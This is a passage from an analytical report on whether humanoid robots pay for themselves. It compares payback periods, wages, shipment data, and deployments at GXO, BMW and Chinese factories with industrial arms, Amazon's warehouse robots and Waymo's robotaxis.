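Wage growth, which these calculations ignore, favours the robot. Agility expects the cost of a worker to rise by 5% a year. If Agility's fees stay the same, the payback period falls from 8 years to about 6 for a single shift, which is still longer than the robot's life, and from 3.7 years to 3.4 in the half-speed case. Wage growth has a larger effect on the total savings that Agility advertises. Huxiu reports that Agility values five years of Digit's work, about 31,000 hours, at $1.1 million and puts the customer's net saving at about $670,000.

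The 120-hour week is the assumption most likely to fail. It means two ten-hour shifts, six days a week, with no weeks off. GeekWire reports that Digit can handle repetitive tasks for up to 20 hours a day, so it may be able to keep this schedule. For humanoids in general, McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* identifies the battery as the main reason they stand idle too much, and suggests fast charging during breaks or battery packs that workers can swap in minutes.

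Even with a better battery, a robot's working hours are limited by the number of shifts a customer runs and by seasonal changes in orders, which Sankar notes are outside Agility's control. A customer whose site runs only one shift in the quiet months has little reason to renew a rental.

### How local wages change the answer

The $30.50 an hour that Agility uses may be high even for the United States. Sankar starts from the median wage for people who move goods by hand, about $18.38 an hour, adds taxes and benefits or a staffing agency's markup, and gets $24 to $28. The table shows how many of the 168 hours in a week a Digit would have to work for its hourly cost to match different wages, assuming it works at a person's speed and all fees are included.

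| Cost of a worker per hour | Break-even if bought | Break-even if rented |
|---|---|---|
| $30.50 (Agility's figure) | 50 hours a week | 67 hours a week |
| $28 (top of Sankar's range) | 55 hours a week | 73 hours a week |
| $24 (bottom of Sankar's range) | 64 hours a week | 86 hours a week |
| $5 (a Chinese factory) | 308 hours a week | 412 hours a week |

The Chinese wage of $5 an hour is the midpoint of a $4 to $6 range that the website Live in the Future gives while discussing Roland Berger's study. The study itself contains no such figure, so the wage is only a rough illustration. A more exact number would hardly change the conclusion, because a purchased Digit would cost about $9 an hour even if it never stopped working, so no schedule could make it competitive with a $5 worker.

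A Chinese factory would be more likely to consider a Chinese robot. China has the cheapest humanoids, but its low wages still make it hard for them to compete with people. At $5 an hour, a worker on a single shift costs about $10,400 a year. Unitree's customers paid an average of about $24,000 per humanoid in the first nine months of 2025, or $4,800 a year over five years. If the robot could match a person at the job, the factory could spend up to $5,600 a year on installation, engineering, software and repairs before the worker became cheaper. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, the factory could spend only $400 a year on them.

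If a humanoid costs about the same to run everywhere, it saves the most where wages are highest. Roland Berger argues that humanoids at $2 an hour could make labour-intensive production viable in Europe again.

High wages alone do not make robots cheaper than people, though. *What work can robots do?*, a study Anthropic published in September 2026, compares robots of all kinds with American workers across about 900 occupations. Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, reports that today's robots could do work that makes up 34% of all US working hours, but only 0.3% for less than a person costs. The study compares the yearly cost of doing the same amount of work, counting purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and supervision.

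Nakamura gives welding as an example. A robot can make the weld, but a factory also has to line up heavy parts, reach awkward places and check the result, and automating all of that costs far more than paying a welder. Both percentages are rough. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to judge what robots can do and what they cost, and the 34% includes work that robots could do only in places rearranged to suit them.

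## Do the humanoid robots now in factories and warehouses pay for themselves?

Estimates of what an hour of humanoid work costs depend on assumptions about how long and how fast the robot works, which only real deployments can test. No published figures yet show that a deployed humanoid saved its customer more than it cost. GXO, one of the most experienced customers, says its humanoids have not yet earned a return.

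### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

Market researchers agree that shipments are growing fast but disagree about the totals. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids (Fortune, 2026), while Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews (2026) lists three different counts. The highest comes from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese group, and covers only Chinese makers.

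| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | Shipments worldwide | About 13,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint Research | Installations worldwide | 16,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | 19,100 |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Shipments worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |

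Counterpoint's figure for robots installed in 2025 is 3,000 higher than Omdia's figure for robots shipped, even though a robot has to ship before anyone can install it. Both firms credit the largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, with about 5,000 robots, so the gap must come from other companies. Counterpoint may count more kinds of machine as humanoids. For example, its market reports cover wheeled models with two arms, which a stricter definition would leave out.

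The gap in 2026 has a different source. Two makers, AgiBot and Unitree, account for about 2,400 of the 2,900 robots that separate the two totals. Counterpoint Research (2026) credits AgiBot with about 9,700 robots and Unitree with more than 7,000. Smart Analytics Global gives them 8,400 and 5,900, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. A stricter definition can't easily explain the difference for Unitree, because its main model, the G1, has a torso, two arms and two legs. The research firms may be counting robots at different points, such as when they leave the factory and when customers receive them.

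Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to ship almost 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and take in about $1.6 billion in revenue. That is roughly $27,000 a robot, less than a seventh of the price of Digit, so most of these robots must be much cheaper than the ones American warehouses are testing.

### Who buys them

Counterpoint also estimates what buyers use the robots for. The last column below applies its percentages to a total of 22,000.

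| Use, January–June 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data production | More than 60% | More than 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

In data production, people guide robots through tasks to record examples for training AI models. The buyer wants the recordings, so it matters little whether the robot does the task more cheaply than a person would. Only the last two rows, about 4,000 robots, cover the factory and warehouse jobs in which an employer would compare a humanoid's cost with a worker's wage.

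TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of the 19,100 robots, up from about 50% a year earlier. This is higher than Counterpoint's estimate for industry, but the two may not conflict, because "commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers or are rented out to dance at events.

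HSBC's estimate is harder to reconcile with the low share of robots that went to factories in the first six months of 2026. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst who visited Chinese suppliers, attributed about 50% of demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations. Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026. For factories to receive half of those, they would have to take almost 80% of the robots shipped in the second half of the year. HSBC is more likely using a broader category, perhaps one that includes robots collecting training data on factory floors.

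Even a robot in a factory may not be doing productive work. Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that the number working was only in the low thousands. According to Nexithon Technologies, Zhou said buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. This is one executive's estimate, but it is consistent with Counterpoint's breakdown.

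### Digit at GXO's warehouse in Georgia

GXO has been renting Agility's Digit robots to move totes at its Flowery Branch warehouse. It announced the rental agreement in June 2024, after a trial in late 2023 (GXO, 2024). Agility's investor slides from October 2026 list three robots at the warehouse, according to Nexithon Technologies. Agility reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task".

The total of 100,000 totes is small for a warehouse, though impressive for a humanoid. Agility announced it in November 2025, about 73 weeks after the rental agreement, which averages about 270 totes a day for the whole site, assuming a five-day week. Neither company has published how many hours the robots worked or how many totes each one moved per hour.

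Digit v5's planned rental price gives a rough idea of what moving those totes might have cost, though GXO was using an older version and may have paid a very different rent. At $8,500 a month plus the $25,000 deployment fee, one robot would have cost about $170,000 over 17 months, or $1.70 a tote. Three robots would have cost about $5.10 a tote. A worker who costs $30.50 an hour would match the lower figure by moving about 18 totes an hour.

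The robots were probably idle for much of that time, as expected in an early deployment, but they would have had to handle many times as many totes a day to justify this rent.

The 98% accuracy figure excludes time when the robot is stopped. If it means 2% of totes go wrong, the site would have about five failures a day, some of which could cost much more than the lift itself. warehouseautomation.ca's *GXO CEO Patrick Kelleher* reports that GXO's humanoids often put stock in the wrong place and that people have to check and correct their work. When an item is misplaced, the warehouse's software has the wrong location for it, and somebody has to find it. GXO hasn't published how much staff time this takes.

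Crowe reports that Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total at nine customer sites. Agility's payback calculation uses 6,240 hours a year per robot. About ten robots working at that rate would reach 65,000 hours in one year, so the company's commercial record is still short.

### Digit at Schaeffler and Toyota

Agility's other industrial customers also have only a few robots each. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, said in December 2025 and again in July 2026 that three Digits were working in its US plants, but Agility's slides show eight. Nexithon Technologies, which compared the two figures, doesn't explain the difference, but Agility may be including robots it has delivered or agreed to supply that aren't working yet.

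After a pilot, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company agreed to rent seven Digit robots. It was deploying three of them in April 2026.

These three customers therefore have 9 working Digits, or 18 counting those under contract. That is too few to show how much staff time a large fleet would need. A technician who looks after three robots adds a lot to the cost of each one, but the same technician might be able to look after thirty.

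### Figure's robots at BMW

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used the Figure 02, made by the American company Figure, in an 11-month pilot. The robots positioned sheet-metal parts for welding and helped build more than 30,000 X3 cars over ten months, according to Carscoops' *BMW’s Newest American Worker Is A Robot That Looks Eerily Human*.

The number of cars is a poor measure of the robots' work, because other machines and people also did a great deal of work on each car. But thirty thousand cars in ten months suggests a pace of about 140 per working day, or one every three and a half minutes in an eight-hour shift. The robots kept up with a real production line at that rate, which is stronger evidence of what they can do than a demonstration. It doesn't show whether they did the job for less than a person or a conventional robot would have cost.

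BMW has since given the newer Figure 03 a different job, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them in a trolley for the assembly line. This job requires more judgement than the first, since the parts vary and don't arrive in a fixed position. BMW describes humanoids as an addition to its existing automation, useful for work that is monotonous, physically awkward or dangerous. An employer might pay extra for a robot to do such work if it reduces injuries or fills a job that people keep leaving.

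### Chinese factories

Some of the best speed figures come from the Chinese deployments. AgiBot's G2 works on production lines for Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car components, according to Counterpoint. Nexithon Technologies reports that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, which is one task every 12.6 seconds. (It calls the maker "PIABOT", apparently a mistake for AgiBot.) A robot with Digit's 98% accuracy would have made about 46 errors over as many tasks.

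The G2 also cut the time per seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9, so it can handle about 40% more parts an hour. The saving depends on whether the 18 seconds was a person's time or that of an earlier version of the robot's program. If it was a person's time, the robot is now faster than a person at this job. Otherwise, it may still be slower.

One perfect shift is also weak evidence of how well a robot would work over a year, because a shift is too short for parts to wear out or for unusual problems to arise. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans".

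UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has raised its full-year target for Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. If it meets that target, thousands of factory robots will soon provide data on cost.

However, rising orders in China don't prove that customers are saving money. Nexithon Technologies reports that China's industry ministry and the regulator of its state-owned companies want the country to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026. Some buyers may be responding to that policy or testing robots in the hope of later savings.

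### Agility's sales and orders

Agility, which went public in November 2026, gets little revenue from its deployments. Its accounts show net sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Its cost of sales was about two and a half times its revenue, so a customer who broke even at those prices would be relying on a subsidy from Agility's investors.

Agility's revenue fell further in the first half of 2026, to $174,362, with no robot sales. That is about $29,000 a month, equal to the planned rent for three or four Digit v5 robots. Agility had more robots than that at customer sites, so many of them must have been earning it very little. Some may have been in trials, and customers may have already bought others.

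Agility's order book looks much stronger, with more than $300 million in orders for Digit v5. All of it comes from one customer, which has agreed to rent 1,000 robots for three years. That is about $8,300 per robot per month, close to the planned list price of $8,500.

The order warrants caution partly because the customer is a related party, meaning it has close financial or management ties to Agility. The revenue also depends on a robot that is still in development, because the customer can hold Agility to agreed milestones, features and specifications. According to Nexithon Technologies, about ten v5 robots have been built so far.

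The order also comes with warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that vest as the robots are deployed. Companies usually give such warrants to the customer. If the customer receives them here, they work like a discount when Agility's share price rises, making the real rent lower than it appears.

Crowe reports that Agility plans to deploy about 800 Digit v5 robots in 2027. Agility doesn't expect to make v5 generally available until the end of that year, so this one order will probably account for most of the 800. If so, the first large test of Digit's economics will take place at a customer that also has an interest in Agility's success.

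### Unitree's profits

Unitree shows that a company can make money selling humanoids. Counterpoint describes it as consistently profitable, and it raised about $905 million when it listed in Shanghai in August 2026. Its shares rose 460% on the first day, according to Crowe.

Unlike Agility's customers, most buyers of Unitree's G1 don't need it to replace a worker. The G1 sells best in research and education, according to Counterpoint. A university that buys one to study walking or teach programming gets full value from it even if it is slow, falls over or runs for only a short time. AgiBot's small X2 also has undemanding customers in China, where companies rent it out for performances. A robot rented out this way may well pay for itself, since its owner earns a fee for each event.

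Unitree's profits are therefore good evidence of demand for affordable humanoids, but little evidence of whether a humanoid can earn back its cost in a factory. Laboratories will buy only a limited number of robots, so to keep growing, Unitree will eventually have to sell to customers who compare the price with wages.

### GXO's view of the return

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said on an earnings call that the company's humanoids had not yet produced a clear return, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). He told Forbes that a return was a couple of years away, Nexithon Technologies reports. His statements are credible because he is enthusiastic about humanoids and has no obvious reason to understate their results.

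FreightWaves' *AI Data Center Demand to TRIPLE by 2030*, a computer-generated summary of an interview with Kelleher, gives some of the numbers behind this view:

- GXO has completed more than 45 humanoid pilots.
- Operating costs are now $10 to $15 an hour and should fall below $10 within two years.
- The price of a humanoid should halve over the same period.
- The total cost should then be $15 to $20 an hour, which Kelleher says is necessary for a return.

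The summary doesn't define these costs, but they allow a rough estimate of what GXO's robots cost now. If the future total of $15 to $20 an hour includes operating costs of just under $10, the machine itself would account for $5 to $10. Today's price is twice as high, so the machine would now account for $10 to $20, assuming the robots work the same number of hours. Adding current operating costs of $10 to $15 gives a total of $20 to $35 an hour.

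Sankar estimates that a US warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour. A humanoid that costs $20 to $35 an hour would have to work at close to human speed, or faster, to save any money. At $15 to $20 an hour, it could be slower and would break even at 54% to 83% of a person's hourly output, depending on where the two hourly costs fall in their ranges.

GXO is expanding its use of humanoids anyway. Digit will start work in early 2027 at two more warehouses, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Both sites will begin with Digit v4, with a move to v5 planned for later.

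GXO has also signed a letter of intent with the American company Apptronik to rent up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. The plan depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In tests that included gathering items into kits, Apollo reached 96% of human efficiency, 商傳媒 reports. If Apollo could do that in a working warehouse for $20 an hour, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost about $21, comfortably less than a worker costs.

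A shortage of workers is one reason to expand before earning a return. Kelleher says that GXO has 25% staff turnover in its warehouses and cannot find enough people (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*). When a job stays empty, the company saves the wage but loses the work, so a robot can be worth more than the wage it replaces. The company also has to recruit and train each new employee.

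GXO also gains experience that it could use if humanoids become cheaper, and renting limits its potential losses. Its commitment to humanoids is still small compared with the rest of its automation. In its *Fourth quarter and full year 2025 earnings call* (2026), GXO said it expected to have nearly 20,000 robots in operation by the end of 2026, and separately mentioned "several" humanoid pilots.

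### An 18-month payback for sewing robots

Sewing robots from the Chinese company Aitu have a more optimistic estimated payback period of 18 months, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Nexithon Technologies cites. The robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, and their work meets quality standards more than 98% of the time. If those are independent steps in the same job, a person would have to deal with about one piece in twenty.

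If a Chinese worker on one shift costs roughly $10,400 a year, a robot that replaces one such worker can cost no more than about $15,600, including installation and running costs, to pay for itself over the 18 months. A robot that replaces workers on two shifts could cost twice as much. Both amounts are plausible for an inexpensive Chinese machine that does one narrow job well. But there is no way to check the estimate without knowing the robot's price, its working hours and the number of workers it replaces.

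Checking whether a humanoid robot pays for itself requires four numbers from the same deployment: the price the customer paid, the hours of useful work, the number of interventions and the money saved. No one has published all four for any humanoid deployment. The figures for Digit (100,000 totes) and the G2 (2,283 tasks) measure output, and a robot could reach either figure while losing money.

GXO may soon have most of these numbers for Apollo. The robots have to meet targets that GXO and Apptronik set together for productivity, safety and operating performance before the 1,000-robot rollout can begin in late 2027.

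## How do humanoids compare with robots that already earn their cost?

Humanoids compete with people and with other machines, some of which have been in commercial use for decades. Industrial arms and wheeled warehouse robots do far more paid work than humanoids. Robotaxis are newer, but they are the closest precedent for embodied AI at commercial scale.

### Industrial arms

A typical industrial robot is a single jointed arm, fixed in place, that repeats a programmed job such as welding or loading a machine. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is about 40 industrial robots for every humanoid shipped that year. China installed 354,000 and the United States almost 38,500. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000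 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

These robots cost about $31,000 each on average, if the two figures used to calculate that average cover the same year. The federation valued a year's installations at $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), and it counted 542,000 installations in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). The average is close to the price of the arm in *Models Matter*. Installation doubled that arm's cost to about $60,000.

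A $60,000 arm that matches a person's speed for one shift a day would pay for itself in about a year, if the worker costs $30 an hour and maintenance is ignored. The arm in *Models Matter* works at a quarter of human speed, so it would take four years on one shift a day, or 16 months if it ran around the clock on every working day. A purchased Digit that matched a person's speed would take eight years on one shift a day, including service fees.

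The federation says that simpler programming and better system integration are also making arms cheaper to deploy and opening up new uses. Some of the AI advances that make humanoids more capable therefore help their competitors too.

### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026. Most of them move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up products or parcels, according to Huxiu's article *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

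Amazon began by automating the walking that warehouse workers did between shelves. Fortune (2025) reports that it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012. Kiva's low, wheeled robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a workstation, where a worker still picks out each item by hand. Moving the shelves was cheap to automate because the robots only have to lift one kind of object.

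Picking has been much harder. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which has a sense of touch, takes products out of crowded compartments. In records from the first three months of 2025, software could not plan a pick for about 19% of requests and passed them to people. Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 (91%) of the 5,157 picks it attempted. Overall, people had to handle about 27% of requests. Huxiu points out that each handover can send a whole set of shelves on an extra trip, in addition to taking up a worker's time.

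The best-known estimate of what Amazon saves, 30 cents per item, is a projection from internal documents that The New York Times obtained. Heise's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots* gives 2027 as the date for reaching that saving. Amazon told reporters that the documents seemed to reflect the view of just one team, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Amazon's official figures don't show whether its robots earn their cost. The company aims to improve its cost of serving customers by 25% at its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, but BTW Media notes that its filings don't separate out spending on robots or savings per item. Robots also create work, and Shreveport needs 30% more staff in maintenance and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

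A saving per item also may not include the cost of injuries. ifeng's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) describes a study that found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind linked to repetitive movement. The robots took over much of the heavy work and left people with faster, more repetitive jobs.

The strongest evidence that Amazon's mobile robots pay for themselves is that the company, which can see its own costs, has kept buying them for 14 years. It doesn't keep every robot. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it in its operations by the following February, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

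### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 by April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In February 2026, more than five years after the public opening, Waymo had 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides and drove over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

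Agility's payback calculation assumes that Digit will work 120 hours a week, which is more than Waymo's cars drive. Each car averages about 1,300 miles a week, or 67 to 89 hours of driving at 15 to 20 miles an hour, a plausible average for city traffic. Digit also has a much shorter commercial record.

Waymo doesn't publish how much its cars cost. At about 19 rides a day, every $100,000 of vehicle cost adds about $2.90 to each ride if the car lasts five years. The car would have to drive almost 350,000 miles in that time, so it's quite possible that it would wear out sooner, which would raise the cost per ride.

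Remote staff add less. About 70 people are on duty at any time to respond to requests from the cars, or one for every 43 vehicles. They give advice, which the driving software can accept or reject, but they don't steer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a US senator questioned, including Waymo, disclosed how often remote staff step in. But 70 people on duty around the clock can give each of the 400,000 weekly rides an average of only 1.8 minutes, so the cars must do nearly all the driving without help.

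The table shows how much the ratio of remote workers to cars matters, assuming each worker costs $30 an hour. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

| Cars per remote worker | Workers on duty for 3,000 cars | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (Waymo) | 70 | $0.88 |
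| 10 | 300 | $3.78 |
| 3 (the former Chinese rule) | 1,000 | $12.60 |
| 1 | 3,000 | $37.80 |

The same arithmetic applies to humanoids. A $30-an-hour supervisor adds $10 to the cost of each hour of robot work when overseeing three robots, but $0.70 when overseeing 43.

Even with so few remote staff, Waymo probably still loses money. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other ventures in a division that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo's own loss therefore can't be calculated. The other ventures also bring in a good part of the revenue, since $372 million from Waymo alone would mean more than $70 a ride at February's pace. Investors who valued Waymo at $126 billion are counting on future profits.

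A humanoid maker may find it harder to reach this scale. Waymo could start with mass-produced cars, and it sells one service on roads with common rules. A humanoid maker has to develop the body as well as the software, and its customers want many jobs done in buildings that have little in common.

### The freeway suspension

A price per mile doesn't reflect the freeway service Waymo lost in November 2026. Three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it operates, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo says the encounters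 with construction zones caused no injuries or collisions.

Before the pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Only two of those, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California. The pause was the second of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

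During a suspension like this, the company still pays for its cars, depots and staff. If a ban cut rides by 10%, these fixed costs would rise by 11% per ride. Waymo is also continuing freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which brings back the labour cost that a driverless car is supposed to remove.

Waymo's cars share the same software, so a few incidents led to restrictions on the whole fleet, whereas a human taxi driver's dangerous mistake may take only one taxi off the road. Similarly, one serious accident could stop every robot in a warehouse that relied on identical humanoids, so the warehouse would need people or other machines ready to take over.

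### The case for the human form

The simplest argument for humanoids is that stairs, doors, shelves, handles and tools are already made for people, so a robot of the same shape could in principle start work without any rebuilding. Building around robots can be very expensive. Amazon plans to spend $536 million on a robotic warehouse in Australia that will still employ more than 1,000 people (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show*). Most of that would buy a new building as well as robots, but the owner of an old warehouse is unlikely to spend even a small part of it to automate a few jobs.

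A humanoid could also do several jobs. Many tasks, like the baker's ingredient checks, are too small to keep a specialised machine busy. A robot that moved totes in the morning and packed kits in the afternoon could spread its cost over both.

A humanoid design that suits many industries could sell in large numbers, which would lower its price. Agility's plan to cut the cost of Digit's parts by 80% depends on selling at that scale.

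Industrial arms give some reason to doubt that volume alone will make humanoids cheap. Arms still cost about $31,000 on average, even though factories install more than 600,000 industrial robots a year and a typical arm has only about six powered joints, compared with 20 to 40 in a humanoid. The comparison is imperfect because arm makers divide those sales among many models. Unitree also already produces small humanoids for about $9,000, though they don't yet do the heavy, continuous work that factories expect of an arm.

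### The case for other shapes

Most factories and warehouses have flat floors, so a robot there rarely needs legs. A wheeled base stays upright on its own, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing and can fall if it loses power, which also makes it harder to certify as safe around people. Wheeled robots can also carry more. Amazon says its wheeled robot Proteus moves carts that weigh close to 400 kg and works at 25 US sites. Digit v5, a humanoid, can lift about 23 kg.

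Some of the best results for humanoids come from a robot without legs. AgiBot's G2, which has two arms on a wheeled base, completed a task every 12.6 seconds in its factory trial.

The human body does not always suit the places where people work. The top compartments on Amazon's shelves are about 2.4 metres high, so workers climb ladders to reach them. Digit v5 reaches about 2.2 metres, so it would fall short too. Amazon developed Vulcan partly to spare workers the climb.

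A fixed machine is usually faster at a single repeated task because it doesn't have to walk, balance or find its position in the room, and its designers can choose motors and grippers for one movement. But it may be worthless when the task changes.

Changing the site can also make the robot's job much easier. atomsfrontier's *The Box Does Half the Picking*, an essay on warehouse robots, contrasts Vulcan's crowded shelves with a newer Amazon system that keeps the same goods in identical, open-topped plastic totes. A robot picking from the totes needs only a camera and a suction cup. The warehouse pays for the totes once, while a more capable robot hand adds to the cost of every robot. This works best for a company like Amazon, which can use the same design at many sites and expects to stay in them for years.

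### Three ways to move a tote

Digit's job at the Flowery Branch warehouse, lifting totes off carts and putting them on a conveyor, is a fair test of these arguments because a humanoid, a wheeled robot with two arms and a fixed machine could each do it.

Legs add little here. Wheeled robots already bring the totes to Digit, so the floor must suit wheels. Legs and related hardware make up about 38% of the estimated parts cost of Tesla's Optimus. If the same share applied to Digit v5, they would cost about $57,000. Even if a wheeled base were free and Agility passed on the whole saving, the five-year cost of owning the robot would fall by only about a seventh, from $400,000 to $343,000. A wheeled robot's larger advantage may be that it falls less often and can work closer to people.

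Fixed machines for this kind of job already exist. Amazon has developed a tote retriever that automatically lifts totes and places them on conveyors. The company's newer system, STARK, takes full totes off a conveyor and places them on carts. Amazon first tried STARK in Barcelona and plans to have it at 15 European sites by 2027.

Amazon hasn't published the price of either machine, but it is possible to calculate how long a job must last for a fixed machine to cost less than Digit. Digit costs $200,000 and can move to another job, so each year of its five-year life costs $40,000, plus $20,000 for each deployment. The owner of the fixed machine has to recover its whole cost from one job:

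Years the job must last = (installed cost of the fixed machine − $20,000) ÷ $40,000

If Digit can split its time equally between two jobs, each job has to cover only $20,000 a year of the robot's price, and the break-even time doubles.

| Installed cost of the fixed machine | If Digit does only this job | If Digit divides its time between two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1 year | 2 years |
| $100,000 | 2 years | 4 years |
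| $140,000 | 3 years | 6 years |
| $220,000 | 5 years | 10 years |

The first row uses the installed cost of the arm in *Models Matter*. A machine that lifts full totes and connects to a conveyor could cost considerably more. The calculation assumes both machines can keep up with the flow of totes. It leaves out servicing, which probably costs less for the fixed machine because it has fewer moving parts. It also assumes the fixed machine has no value after the job ends, which favours Digit.

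Amazon runs its own warehouses, so it can expect to move totes between the same two points for long enough that a fixed machine pays for itself. GXO runs warehouses for other companies, and a client may leave or change the layout when its contract ends. A robot that can move to the next site is therefore worth more to GXO than to Amazon, but a wheeled robot with two arms could also be moved. Digit's legs would justify their cost only if its other jobs involved stairs, uneven floors or spaces too tight for a wheeled base.

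## Why do humanoids do less work per hour than people?

A robot pays for itself only if it gets enough done per hour. Most estimates put a humanoid's output at half a person's or less. Humanoids fall behind when objects vary or when somebody has to fix their mistakes. Slow movement explains little of the gap, because some humanoids already keep up with people at a single repeated task.

### How much humanoids get done

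JPMorgan estimates that two humanoids match one worker, a productivity ratio of 0.5. Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, said in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 factory robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). He said this applied only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTech hoped to reach 80% by 2027.

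A slow robot can match a person's daily output by working longer, provided it isn't too slow. At 80% of a person's speed, it needs ten hours to match an eight-hour shift, and at 50% it needs 16. At 30% it needs almost 27 hours, so it couldn't do one worker's daily work even if it never stopped. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that 80% might be enough for factories, since robots don't take breaks or holidays.

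In August 2026, UBTech vice president Jiao Jichao sounded more optimistic. He said a robot's total output over eight hours could gradually catch up with a person's because the robot doesn't tire. But he gave no measurements, and Yicai tags the article with his interview as advertising, so the January figures are better evidence.

The best published result comes from Figure, whose robots worked at BMW. In May 2026, its Figure 03 robot and an intern spent about ten hours scanning parcels' barcodes and placing the parcels on a conveyor. The robot sorted 12,732 parcels and the intern 12,924, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. The averages of 2.83 seconds a parcel for the robot and 2.79 for the intern appear to be the whole shift divided by the number of parcels. If so, and if the intern took breaks, the intern averaged less than 2.79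 seconds a parcel while working.

| Robot | Work | Output compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in general (Fraunhofer IPA) | Depends on the job | 10–50% |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, quality control | 30–50% |
| Humanoids in general (JPMorgan) | Not specified | About 50% |
| Apptronik Apollo | Tests that included gathering items into kits | 96% |
| Figure 03 | Sorting parcels | 98.5% |

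Figure's robots also kept up their pace overnight. In a livestream from the company's headquarters that month, they sorted more than 30,000 parcels in 24 hours, or about one every 2.9 seconds, according to goargulaainews.web.app's summary of a Business Insider report (2026). Outside experts noticed pauses and occasional errors. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, said the robots were still far from fully autonomous logistics workers.

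The two highest figures come from tests of a narrow job. Real sites are less orderly, and Chaddha and Minevich list the usual problems: packaging changes, objects arrive in odd positions, people step into the aisle and somebody moves the equipment. An employer whose work varies like this should plan for a ratio of 0.5 or less until a trial at its own site shows a higher one.

### Hands and the sense of touch

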